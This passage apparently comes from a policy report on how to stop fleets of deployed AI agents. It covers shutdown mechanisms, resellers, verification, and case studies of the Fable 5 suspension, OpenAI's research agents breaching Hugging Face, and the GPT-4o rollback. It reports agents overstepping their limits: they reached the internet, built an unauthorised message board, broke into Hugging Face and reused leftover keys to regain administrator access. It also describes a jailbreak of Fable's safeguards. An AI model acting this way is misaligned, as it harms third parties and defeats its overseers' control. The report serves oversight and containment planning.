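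Stopping an agent may cause other jobs to start. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) gives the example of a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. Lu is writing about test environments, where a shutdown controller can consult a record of everything each agent has started and disable such a trigger before stopping the agent. In an emergency, nobody could search the schedules of a million agents before stopping them. Cutting off the model at once and looking for triggers afterwards would probably be better, since the cutoff also disables any triggered task that needs the model.

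Lu warns that a shutdown may also interrupt unrelated tasks if the record of delegated work is incomplete. After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI accepted that disruption and paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume.

Even a complete record of which agent started which might not have included the connections between agents in that case. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. An operator who stopped one agent and everything it had launched could easily have left hundreds of its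 collaborators running.

### Telling resellers and customers

Where a cloud company resells the model, the developer has to pass the stop order on, and the reseller has to check that it is genuine. *The Law of Stop* (2026) warns that agents may obey a stop command without verifying who sent it. If a reseller made the same mistake, a forged message could cut off service to thousands of businesses, so a short delay for authentication is worthwhile. The delay can be very short if the two companies have agreed on a signed command in advance. Otherwise, the order may have to wait until someone can be reached by phone, which could take longer at night.

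Contracts often don't settle how others are notified of incidents or what each vendor must do. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop saw a need for stronger terms on both. They also cautioned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can reach many connected services. Voluntary notification can be slow. OpenAI told Australia about a breach there 84 days after it happened, by TechRadar's count.

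Customers then have to find their own agents. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that Kiteworks, a software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 percent of their organisations had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time, compared with the 60 percent it had predicted. The lawyer Nikki Bhargava explained in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* (2026) that large companies don't always know when a supplier has switched on AI features in software they already use. Some now ask for stop clauses in their contracts because they can't control the supplier's systems.

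An inventory of agents helps most if it is linked to a way of stopping them. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises companies to list their agents and give each one its own revocable identity on a cloud platform such as Amazon's Bedrock. For agents on a customer's own computers, the security company CrowdStrike sells a tool that ends the agent's process, prevents it from restarting and cuts its network access. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews, in *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop in time. A fleet-wide order makes this easier because the customer only has to identify the agents that use the model, without working out which ones are misbehaving.

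### Confirming that the fleet has stopped

After these steps, someone has to check that the agents have stopped. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* warns that a dashboard can show no activity while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. Lu recommends a separate verifier that looks for running processes and pending tasks and tests whether the agent's access has ended. The verifier runs after the stop, so it doesn't delay the shutdown.

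Zhu and Wang allow for three results: the work has stopped, it hasn't, or nobody can tell. A missing answer counts as "indeterminate", however long the operator has waited. This would be a sensible standard for the confirmation that the AI Kill Switch Act would require after an order. A truthful confirmation for a large fleet would have to list the places the company could not check.

An agent may also have left behind a way to return. In October, NIST and two US security agencies published guidance for companies that train and test advanced agents. According to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, it advises them to disable every password and key the agent could have used, rebuild the affected systems from verified versions and search for hidden ways back in. For a customer with a few hundred agents, this could take far longer than stopping the agents.

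### Weights outside the developer's reach

Some customers hold a model's weights under contract. The developer knows whom to call and can send the order directly to any system with a network connection. If a system is air-gapped, somebody on site has to carry out the order.

The developer could instead build the system to stop unless it receives a new licence code every day. Computer scientists call this kind of arrangement a lease, meaning a right that lapses unless it is renewed, and Zhu and Wang list leases among the useful ways to limit how long access lasts. The longest possible delay between a stop order and the shutdown is then the length of the lease. But a missed delivery of the code would also stop the system, which buyers of air-gapped systems want to avoid.

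A developer that releases open weights has no customer list, and users can remove any licence check. It can publish a warning and ask websites to take down the file, but takedowns prevent only new downloads. According to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, his AI Kill Switch Act as written would not affect open models, but his side has not ruled out including them in an alert system later.

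Whoever holds stolen weights will try to stay hidden, which is harder with the largest models because they need tens of chips or more. Most machines of that kind are in data centres, whose operators could switch them off once someone had found the right ones. Smaller models can run on ordinary computers. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI exists "at every level", from phones to data centres, and that you would have to find all of it before you could shut it down.

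For closed models, preventing instances that a stop order can't reach is much more promising than tracking them down later. The October guidance singles out copying a model's weights and running unmonitored inference, either of which could create such instances. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (National Law Review, 2026) summarises all ten of the guidance's practices.

### A worked example with a million agents

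Residual activity measures what a stop order has missed so far. It is the number of instances still running at time t after the order, added up over all the places where the fleet runs:

R(t) = N₁(t) + N₂(t) + … + Nₖ(t)

Here N₁(t) is the number still running in the first place, N₂(t) the number in the second, and so on for all k places.

The table describes an invented fleet of 1,000,000 agents. The developer's own service runs 700,000 of them, of which 99 percent stop within two minutes of the order and the rest within an hour. The table assumes that this slowest 1 percent are all still running after five minutes. Resellers run 250,000. None of these stop in the first 30 minutes, but 99 percent stop within an hour and the rest within a day. Another 45,000 run on customers' machines and stop at various times between one hour and one day. The last 5,000 run on copied weights and never stop.

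| Where the agents run | At the order | After 5 minutes | After 1 hour | After 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's service | 700,000 | 7,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Resellers | 250,000 | 250,000 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Customers' machines | 45,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 | 0 |
| Copied weights | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| **Residual activity** | **1,000,000** | **307,000** | **52,500** | **5,000** |

After five minutes, the developer could truthfully announce that it had stopped 99 percent of the agents on its service, even though almost a third of the fleet was still running. Perfecting its own shutdown would stop only 7,000 of the remaining 307,000 agents. If the resellers matched the developer's speed, 247,500 of them would stop, about 35 times as many, so a company in this position should spend its next month of work on its reseller contracts.

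The slow groups matter even more over a whole day. If the agents in each group stop at a steady rate within their time window, the fleet does about 915,000 agent-hours of work in the 24 hours after the order. Customers' machines account for about 61 percent of this work, though they ran only 4.5 percent of the agents. The developer's service accounts for less than 2 percent.

But all these figures count from when the order is given. The whole fleet keeps running while people detect the problem and decide what to do, so an hour's delay adds 1,000,000 agent-hours, more than the total for the 24 hours after the order. For this fleet, deciding an hour sooner would prevent more agent-hours than making every later step instantaneous.

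The total stop time of this fleet is infinite because 5,000 agents never stop. Lawmakers who want a deadline would do better to set one for each place where agents run, or for a share of the fleet. In this fleet, about 95 percent of agents have stopped after an hour and 99.5 percent after a day. Lawmakers would also need to consider what the remaining agents can do, since one agent with access to a power grid matters more than a thousand that summarise email.

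### When the harness changes models

In the example, an agent counts as stopped once it has lost its model. Thinh Nguyen, the Florida law professor who thinks that only an internet shutdown would guarantee a stop, disputes this. He told USA TODAY that an agent is like a play, with the model as the actor and the harness as the stage, script and audience. Another model can take over, as an understudy would, so the harness has to be shut down, and it often runs on several computers at once.

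His premise is sound for a harness that someone has set up to switch models, with an account or key for each supplier. How much of the problem remains after a switch also depends on its source. If the harmful goal is in the harness's instructions or the log of earlier steps, the new model will receive it too. If the fault is in the old model's weights, the new model may refuse the task or do it properly, unless it shares the fault. Switching is therefore a bigger worry when a criminal is running the harness than when a fleet malfunctions.

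His conclusion doesn't follow, though, because a harness needs a machine to run on, a model to call and access to the systems it acts on. Taking away any one of these stops the task without an internet shutdown. According to Gulf News, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August guidance that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, as well as stopping the agents' own processes.

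Removing the model is the hardest of these options because the developers would have to act together. A company that cuts off a harness doesn't know whose model the harness will use next, and the next company sees only an ordinary customer with a long task log. The developers could share account details or task descriptions, but they would need a legal basis and an agreed way to do it quickly. Cutting off the machine that runs the harness may be easier, but only if someone knows which machine it is.

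Even an internet shutdown wouldn't guarantee that every agent stops. An agent whose harness and small open model are on the same computer can keep working without a connection. It couldn't take money from a remote bank account, but it could still delete files or control equipment on the local network.

After the harness and the model are shut down, somebody still has to deal with the actions the agent has already taken. Gulf News notes that the business has to find out whether a payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. Customer records the agent changed stay changed until somebody corrects them.

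### RAND's study of last resorts

Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who also spoke to USA TODAY, has tested Nguyen's conclusion most thoroughly. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), he imagined an AI that had spread around the world, or soon would, and was about to cause a catastrophe. He looked for measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice, and chose three to evaluate: shutting down the internet, detonating nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics, and releasing other AI programs to fight the rogue one.

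He examined three ways of shutting down the internet. One is to attack the system that networks use to share routes for traffic. For this to work, nearly all the large "backbone" networks would have to withdraw their routes at the same time, and most of the companies that run them are probably outside the United States.

Another option is to disable the domain name system, which translates names such as those of websites into numerical addresses. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States, so Vermeer considers this more manageable. However, other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

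The last way is to cut physical connections. By one count, networks meet at more than 1,500 exchange points, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But satellites and private links would remain, and Vermeer thinks disconnecting the whole internet in any useful time would be physically impossible.

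Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. Copies would still be on their machines, and people would have to do the hardest part of the job, finding and removing them, without the internet to coordinate the work. The shutdown would probably also be incomplete. Together, these problems count heavily against Nguyen's idea of a guarantee.

Using nuclear weapons to disable the AI would be a worse option. A high-altitude detonation creates an electromagnetic pulse of up to 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and possibly destroy the small electronics attached to it. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, and many data centres might offer similar protection. Each detonation would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50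 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The pulses might well do more damage to the power grid than to the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that this option may not be viable.

He thinks the AI programs are relatively more likely to work, though still highly speculative. What he calls "digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would track down the rogue and delete it. The hunter could have whole data centres to run on, while its target would have only the machines it could break into. But the hunter might be too weak to win if its makers kept it under tight control, and it might go rogue itself if they didn't.

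Vermeer calls his analysis preliminary, and its scenario is much more extreme than a faulty fleet or a few thousand stolen copies. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, but he recommends considering them when authorities can identify specific targets. He expects that countries and companies could carry out far more of these measures, and faster, if they had planned them together before the crisis.

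## Cases in which a deployed model was withdrawn or contained

Nobody has had to try any of Vermeer's last resorts, but companies have withdrawn or contained their own models. Three cases are publicly documented well enough to show how long the steps took. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended two models after an order from the US government. In July 2026 OpenAI had to stop models that had broken into Hugging Face during a test. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back a faulty update to ChatGPT.

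### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available to the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. They told Anthropic, and *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised it with White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's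 Fable* (2026).

Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. Both models were still running when the deadline passed.

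The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had imposed a licence requirement, although press reports often describe it as an order to shut the models down. Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model, and the department counted giving any foreign national access as a transfer, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States. The requirement would last until the department revised or withdrew it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic itself decided on the worldwide shutdown, but it had little real choice because the rule applied at once, Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties, and the company had no reliable way to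 check a user's nationality.

Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule against exports that might end up with foreign military intelligence.

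Neither fits the case easily. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or source code, so it is hard to call the reply a "release" of the technology. The department could answer that a rival can train its own model on enough replies. But the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

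In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was less critical of the government and found its legal basis at least plausible. He thought a control on the weights alone would be the cleanest legal fit, but it would not have affected ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. It would have shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the jailbreak.

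A month later Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing body. He also said the rules did not require other departments to review the order, and none had. The lack of outside review helps explain how officials went from the first warning to a signed letter in about a day. It also left nobody outside Commerce to check the evidence. Anthropic later wrote that researchers from the same centre had found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

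### From the letter to the cutoff

Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 p.m., about three and a half hours after the letter, according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's cloud division posted a notice 36 minutes later. Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Axios reported that users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m.

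The stop took a little over four and a half hours from the letter and nine hours from the telephone call. That would be very slow for a fleet that was doing damage. But the times are weak evidence about Anthropic's engineering, because its executives were still arguing with officials for part of the period and the company has not published how long the technical work took. The interval between the two notices is more encouraging, because it suggests that a stop can reach a large reseller within about an hour on a Friday night, at least when the reseller has no reason to object.

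Companies that offered Fable through their own products were less ready. GitHub (2026), which offers Claude models in its Copilot programming assistant, suspended Fable across all Copilot products the same day and left the other Claude models running. Its competitor GitLab still listed Fable as an option after the model had stopped working. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) records that everyone who selected Fable got an error, and that the error rate in GitLab's agent service stayed high until engineers removed the model. Users then had to choose another model by hand. At 4:25 a.m. Eastern time, seven and a half hours after Anthropic's own notice, the web host Netlify told customers that their requests to Fable were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026).

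Those failed requests were also the closest thing to public confirmation that the stop had worked. When all of a reseller's calls fail, they inadvertently test whether the stop took effect, while a status page records only what the company intends.

Anthropic could carry out some selective shutdowns quickly. A few weeks earlier, the government had asked it to end one foreign telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had done so promptly. A developer can cut off a named customer by closing its account. Officials who want any other kind of selective shutdown would do well to ask the developer which categories its systems can distinguish before writing the order.

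### Eighteen days without Fable

Customers could still use Anthropic's older models. Many security specialists thought the government had made a mistake, and Reuters reported that more than 80 signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration among customers in the cybersecurity and technology industries. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

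Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. Ten days later Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). This time he attached a list of organisations and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, so Anthropic could comply without checking anyone's nationality. His letter did not mention Fable.

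The Trump administration lifted the export restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials. Fable 5 had been available to the public for three days before it was suspended. It returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, after a suspension of about 18 days, and the company promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible.

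Fable returned to service with a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also stopped a larger number of harmless programming requests, which Anthropic passed to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company maintained that the jailbreak had never exposed anything unusual. It found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the one working demonstration of an attack.

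If Anthropic is right, for two and a half weeks the government stopped one supplier from offering an ability that was widely available. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, disputed this, saying that a trusted partner had shown the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. The test results favour Anthropic's account, though they are its own. In either case, the dispute was over whether to withdraw the model, so a better shutdown mechanism would not have resolved it.

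### Detecting and stopping OpenAI's research models

In the Hugging Face case, it took weeks to understand the activity. Once they understood it, everyone agreed that it had to stop. The activity came mainly from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, but also from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI kept the customer version of GPT-5.6 Sol available throughout.

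In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet, both of which OpenAI had meant to prevent. This information did not reach the leaders who needed it, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 4 July the agents overloaded a server that supplied software to the test machines. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server, but OpenAI did not stop the agents that were abusing it. Tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

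The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's machines on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face noticed early the following week, using AI to sort its security alerts. It removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled stolen credentials and told the police. When it announced the attack on 16 July, it still did not know whose model was responsible (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). A victim without that information can only defend its own systems, because it does not know whom to ask to shut down the fleet.

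Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. This would also help in a shutdown, since no one outside the company running the model could switch it off.

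On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, eight days after the first code execution at Hugging Face, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity, and staff began stopping the tests. The alert concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's internal systems, which had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already cancelled two of them. OpenAI (2026) told the public the source of the breach on 21 July.

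Stopping the tests did not stop every copy of the model. In its technical report, OpenAI gives this sequence:

- On 20 July responders ended six processes that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and blocked the test from running at all.
- By 23 July staff had reported that all work using the research model's family was shut down, and they had locked its weights.
- On 25 July the company stopped all training and inference related to the model, and the same for models derived from it.
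- On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

The last item came a day after OpenAI publicly described the research model as deactivated. That statement may have been accurate, because the version found running may have been a different model. But it took ten days from the alert to find the last known running member of the family, even though it was inside one company's research systems and there were no customers or resellers to contact.

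Shutting down one model would not have been enough, because on 19 July agents running a different research model found signing keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI had to stop the models and rebuild the cluster. It kept the weights, but moved them to restricted storage and began to change the keys that protect them.

OpenAI says the monitors it uses now would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The monitors in place in July did not cover these tests, though covering them would have been easy compared with dealing with what followed. The estimate probably overstates how well the new monitors would have worked, because OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what had happened. The 30-minute rule came out of this incident, along with clearer instructions on who may stop a run and who may restart it.

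### Rollbacks and retirements

Most withdrawals are more routine. In a rollback, a company replaces a new version with the previous one, so customers still have a model to use. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after an update completed on 25 April 2025 made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. A week after the update, OpenAI admitted that some of its testers had felt before the launch that the model was slightly off, but other tests had looked good and it went ahead.

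By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had accepted that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. A rollback takes more work than a stop, since the servers have to load another version while they continue to answer customers. This is a small example of a graduated response, in which a fast partial fix reduces the problem until the complete one is in place.

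OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users complained, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. Many of those who complained had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, which its more capable replacement did not preserve. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Business customers get notice before a model is retired, and sometimes exceptions. On 31 March 2026 GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot would drop Claude Sonnet 4 on 1 May, then on 1 May postponed the removal to 6 May. It also warned that administrators might have to change their settings before staff could use the suggested replacement, so a fallback can exist without being available to the people who need it. On 31 July GitHub (2026) gave a month's notice for six more models, but kept one of them for individuals with annual subscriptions. Companies that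 need a month's notice and an exemption for a routine retirement have had little practice at withdrawing a model immediately or for every user.

GitHub also removed models by accident. On 17 June, while Fable was already suspended, a faulty configuration change took most of Copilot's frontier models out of service in every region, according to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026). Engineers reversed the change, and the disruption lasted about 70 minutes. For GitHub's customers, this one change by a reseller had a wider effect than the Commerce Department's letter, though it happened when usage was low and they could still use the remaining models.

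### Conditions that no case has tested

| Stage | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | OpenAI's research model, 2026 | GPT-4o update, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | Amazon's report, by 11 June | Messages between agents, late May | Testers' doubts before launch |
| Decision | Commerce, then Anthropic, 12 June | OpenAI, from 19 July | OpenAI, 27–28 April |
| Stop | About 10 p.m. on 12 June | 19–29 July | About 24 hours from 28 April |
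| Confirmation | Status notices and resellers' errors | Reported 23 July; another version found 29 July | OpenAI's own statement |
| Return | Partners from 26 June, public from 1 July | Weights kept in restricted storage | Previous version restored |

In each case, noticing the problem or deciding how to respond took longer than carrying out the first effective measure. The developers were also well placed to act, because they ran the models themselves or dealt with cooperative resellers, and no customer had a copy of the weights.

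None of the models is known to have resisted shutdown. Fable took no part in the argument about its suspension. In July, the agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI wiped it, but they were looking for answers to a test, and OpenAI's account of its response describes no attempt by the agents to keep themselves running. They were well placed to try, because by 19 July they had administrator access to a cluster that supported their test machines. A stop order sent through that cluster would have passed through systems they could alter.

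No developer has had to stop a fleet that was failing at many companies at once. Fable was working normally when Anthropic withdrew it, and the July agents ran in OpenAI's own research systems, although they did their damage elsewhere. In June, resellers had to remove only one model and could still offer many others. If a fault had affected the whole Claude family, GitHub and GitLab could not have sent their users to an older Claude model, and everyone would have needed another supplier on the same evening.

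Essential services were hardly involved either. Few organisations could have come to depend on a model that was three days old, and in GitHub's business plans it was off until an administrator enabled it. The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back included operators and defenders of critical infrastructure, which suggests that officials saw some harm in leaving them without it. But Anthropic had supplied the model for finding weaknesses in software, so losing it for two weeks would delay a security team in finding them but would not stop the power station it protects from running.

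## What breaks when AI embedded in infrastructure stops

A model that schedules a power station's output would be harder to withdraw than one that looks for vulnerabilities in the station's software. An agent that stops may leave equipment running with nobody in charge, or a job half done in somebody else's systems, whereas a person using a chatbot that stops loses an answer and can look elsewhere.

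A payments agent that stops mid-task may have taken money from one account without yet paying it into the other. A hospital referral agent could stop after taking a patient off one waiting list and before adding them to the next, and nobody would know to look for that patient. A network agent may have removed an old configuration before activating the new one. Power scheduling tolerates interruption the least, because supply must always match demand. If the scheduling agent stops, its last plan becomes less accurate every hour.

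### Half-finished work

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that creates an invoice, updates a business record and notifies the customer. If the connection drops during the first step, the agent can't determine whether the invoice exists. Rerunning the whole task may bill the customer twice, and abandoning it may leave work undone that the business was obliged to do.

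A search that finds no invoice doesn't prove that the original request failed, because the request may still be on its way. Some services let an agent attach a key to each request, and ignore a second request with the same key. But keys can expire, so if a harness resumed after a suspension as long as Fable's 18 days, the service might treat its retry as a new order.

Engineers reverse a finished step through compensation, a second action that makes up for the first, such as a refund for a payment. Some actions can't be compensated, such as sending a message that somebody has already read. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in advance into compensable, partly compensable and non-compensable, and requiring explicit permission for the last kind. It also warns that reversing one agent's work is hard when several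 agents' actions are interleaved, which would be common when a whole fleet stops.

Some recovery tools use a language model to choose the reversing steps. *SagaLLM* (2025) describes a system that records the inputs and outputs of each step so that it can reverse the step even if the original agent is unavailable. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that the language model this system relies on may choose the wrong reversal. In a fleet-wide shutdown, that model may also have been shut down. Customers therefore need to have reversing steps that ordinary software or people can carry out in place before a shutdown.

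Researchers have paid little attention to this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works related to agents that keep records between sessions, calls rollback "the rarest capability". Commercial products may be ahead of the research, but the results so far are modest. Zhu and colleagues had two language models try to finish interrupted tasks in a simulation. With advice from a planning program, the models reached a confirmed completion in 30 of 58 runs, compared with 9 of 58 without it. The planner knew every way each service might behave, which a real business seldom would.

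*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) places responsibility for reversing an agent's effects on whoever controls the environment it runs in, which may be the customer, the platform or both. A developer that stops its fleet would therefore leave much of the cleanup to its customers.

### Safe states and wind-down

Plant engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A refinery holds material at high pressure and temperature, and cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the gas release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. *The Law of Stop* describes how operators bring a plant down in a fixed order to a safe state, where it can remain without causing harm. In a common design, a loss of power or signal automatically moves the process towards that state.

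Machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first. For an AI agent, cutting off the model immediately is like cutting the power. In a controlled stop, the harness would accept no new tasks, finish or reverse the current step, and give a person a list of unfinished tasks before the model was cut off.

The safe state for a stopped AI system depends on its job. A payments agent can queue new transfers once it has completed or reversed the old ones. A power scheduler can't do nothing, so its safe state might be a cautious plan that engineers prepared in advance and human dispatchers can adjust. The EU AI Act doesn't define the safe state it requires. *The Law of Stop* examined forty laws, standards and company policies and found none that specifies the order in which to carry out a stop.

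A wind-down lets a faulty agent keep acting for longer. If the fault is in the model, asking it to tidy up gives it more chances to do harm. Ordinary software in the harness should therefore run the wind-down, and the developer should cut off the model at a set time limit even if the wind-down is unfinished. A few extra minutes may be worthwhile for a payments system, but not for an agent that is attacking other people's computers.

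After the wind-down, people may have to take over. Suppose a hospital's agents process 1,000 referrals a day, and the remaining staff can process 200. After five days without the agents, 4,000 referrals are waiting. When the agents return, they and the staff can process 1,200 a day, but 1,000 new ones arrive daily, so clearing the backlog takes another 20 days. Keeping more trained staff would shorten the recovery, but the hospital may have bought the agents to reduce its staff.

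### How far essential services depend on a few suppliers

The best figures come from finance, where Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* that 76 percent of surveyed firms used OpenAI's models, 57 percent used Google's and 35 percent used Anthropic's. The three largest cloud companies served more than 80 percent of firms. Just over half of firms were adopting agents, although most of those were still running pilots.

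These shares overlap, with at least 33 percent of firms using both OpenAI and Google. Using both doesn't mean a firm can readily replace one with the other. A bank that uses one company's model for fraud checks and another's for customer service loses one of those functions whenever either supplier stops.

The figures also measure how widely firms use AI, but the harm from a shutdown depends on what they use it for. Four of the five most common uses were back-office work, but 58 percent of firms were at least piloting AI for fraud detection and 54 percent for credit risk. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) concluded that firms apparently made limited use of generative AI in critical functions. That conclusion is more than a year old and may no longer hold. The board, which coordinates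 the work of national financial authorities, also found that those authorities had trouble judging which AI services were critical.

Older British figures show the same concentration. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three cloud providers accounted for 73 percent of those that firms reported, and the top three model providers for 44 percent. Large banks have since spread their AI use across more suppliers. OpenAI's share of their disclosed AI uses fell from roughly half to about a third by the end of 2025, according to Banking Exchange's *Banks Reduce Reliance on OpenAI Models, Analysis Reveals*.

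There seem to be no comparable figures for hospitals, power, water and telecommunications. A useful survey would record which tasks depend on which model and how long each service could run without it. Until someone collects that information, officials considering a shutdown will have to guess its effects.

### CrowdStrike: 78 minutes to withdraw, days to repair

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 shows what can happen when one supplier's mistake disables computers at many essential services. At 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released an update to its security software containing 21 fields of data for a program that expected 20, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The mismatch crashed the program and, because the security software runs deep inside Windows, crashed Windows too. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a bug in the software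 that checked updates let the error through.

Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update hit 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 percent of the total, Cybersecurity Dive reported. That was enough to disrupt airlines, banks, hospitals, police departments and emergency call centres, according to Nadeau's *Recent CrowdStrike outage*.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. This protected machines that had not yet received it, but many that had kept restarting. Some customers recovered within hours, though at first people had to repair machines by hand. The company introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. By the end of 24 July, more than 97 percent of its Windows sensors (the installed copies of its software) were online, and by 29 July about 99 percent were.

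It took nearly 11 days from the release to get 99 percent of sensors online, about 200 times as long as withdrawing the update. The percentages overstate the speed of the repair because they include sensors that never crashed. If half of all sensors had crashed, 97 percent online would mean that 6 percent of those were still down.

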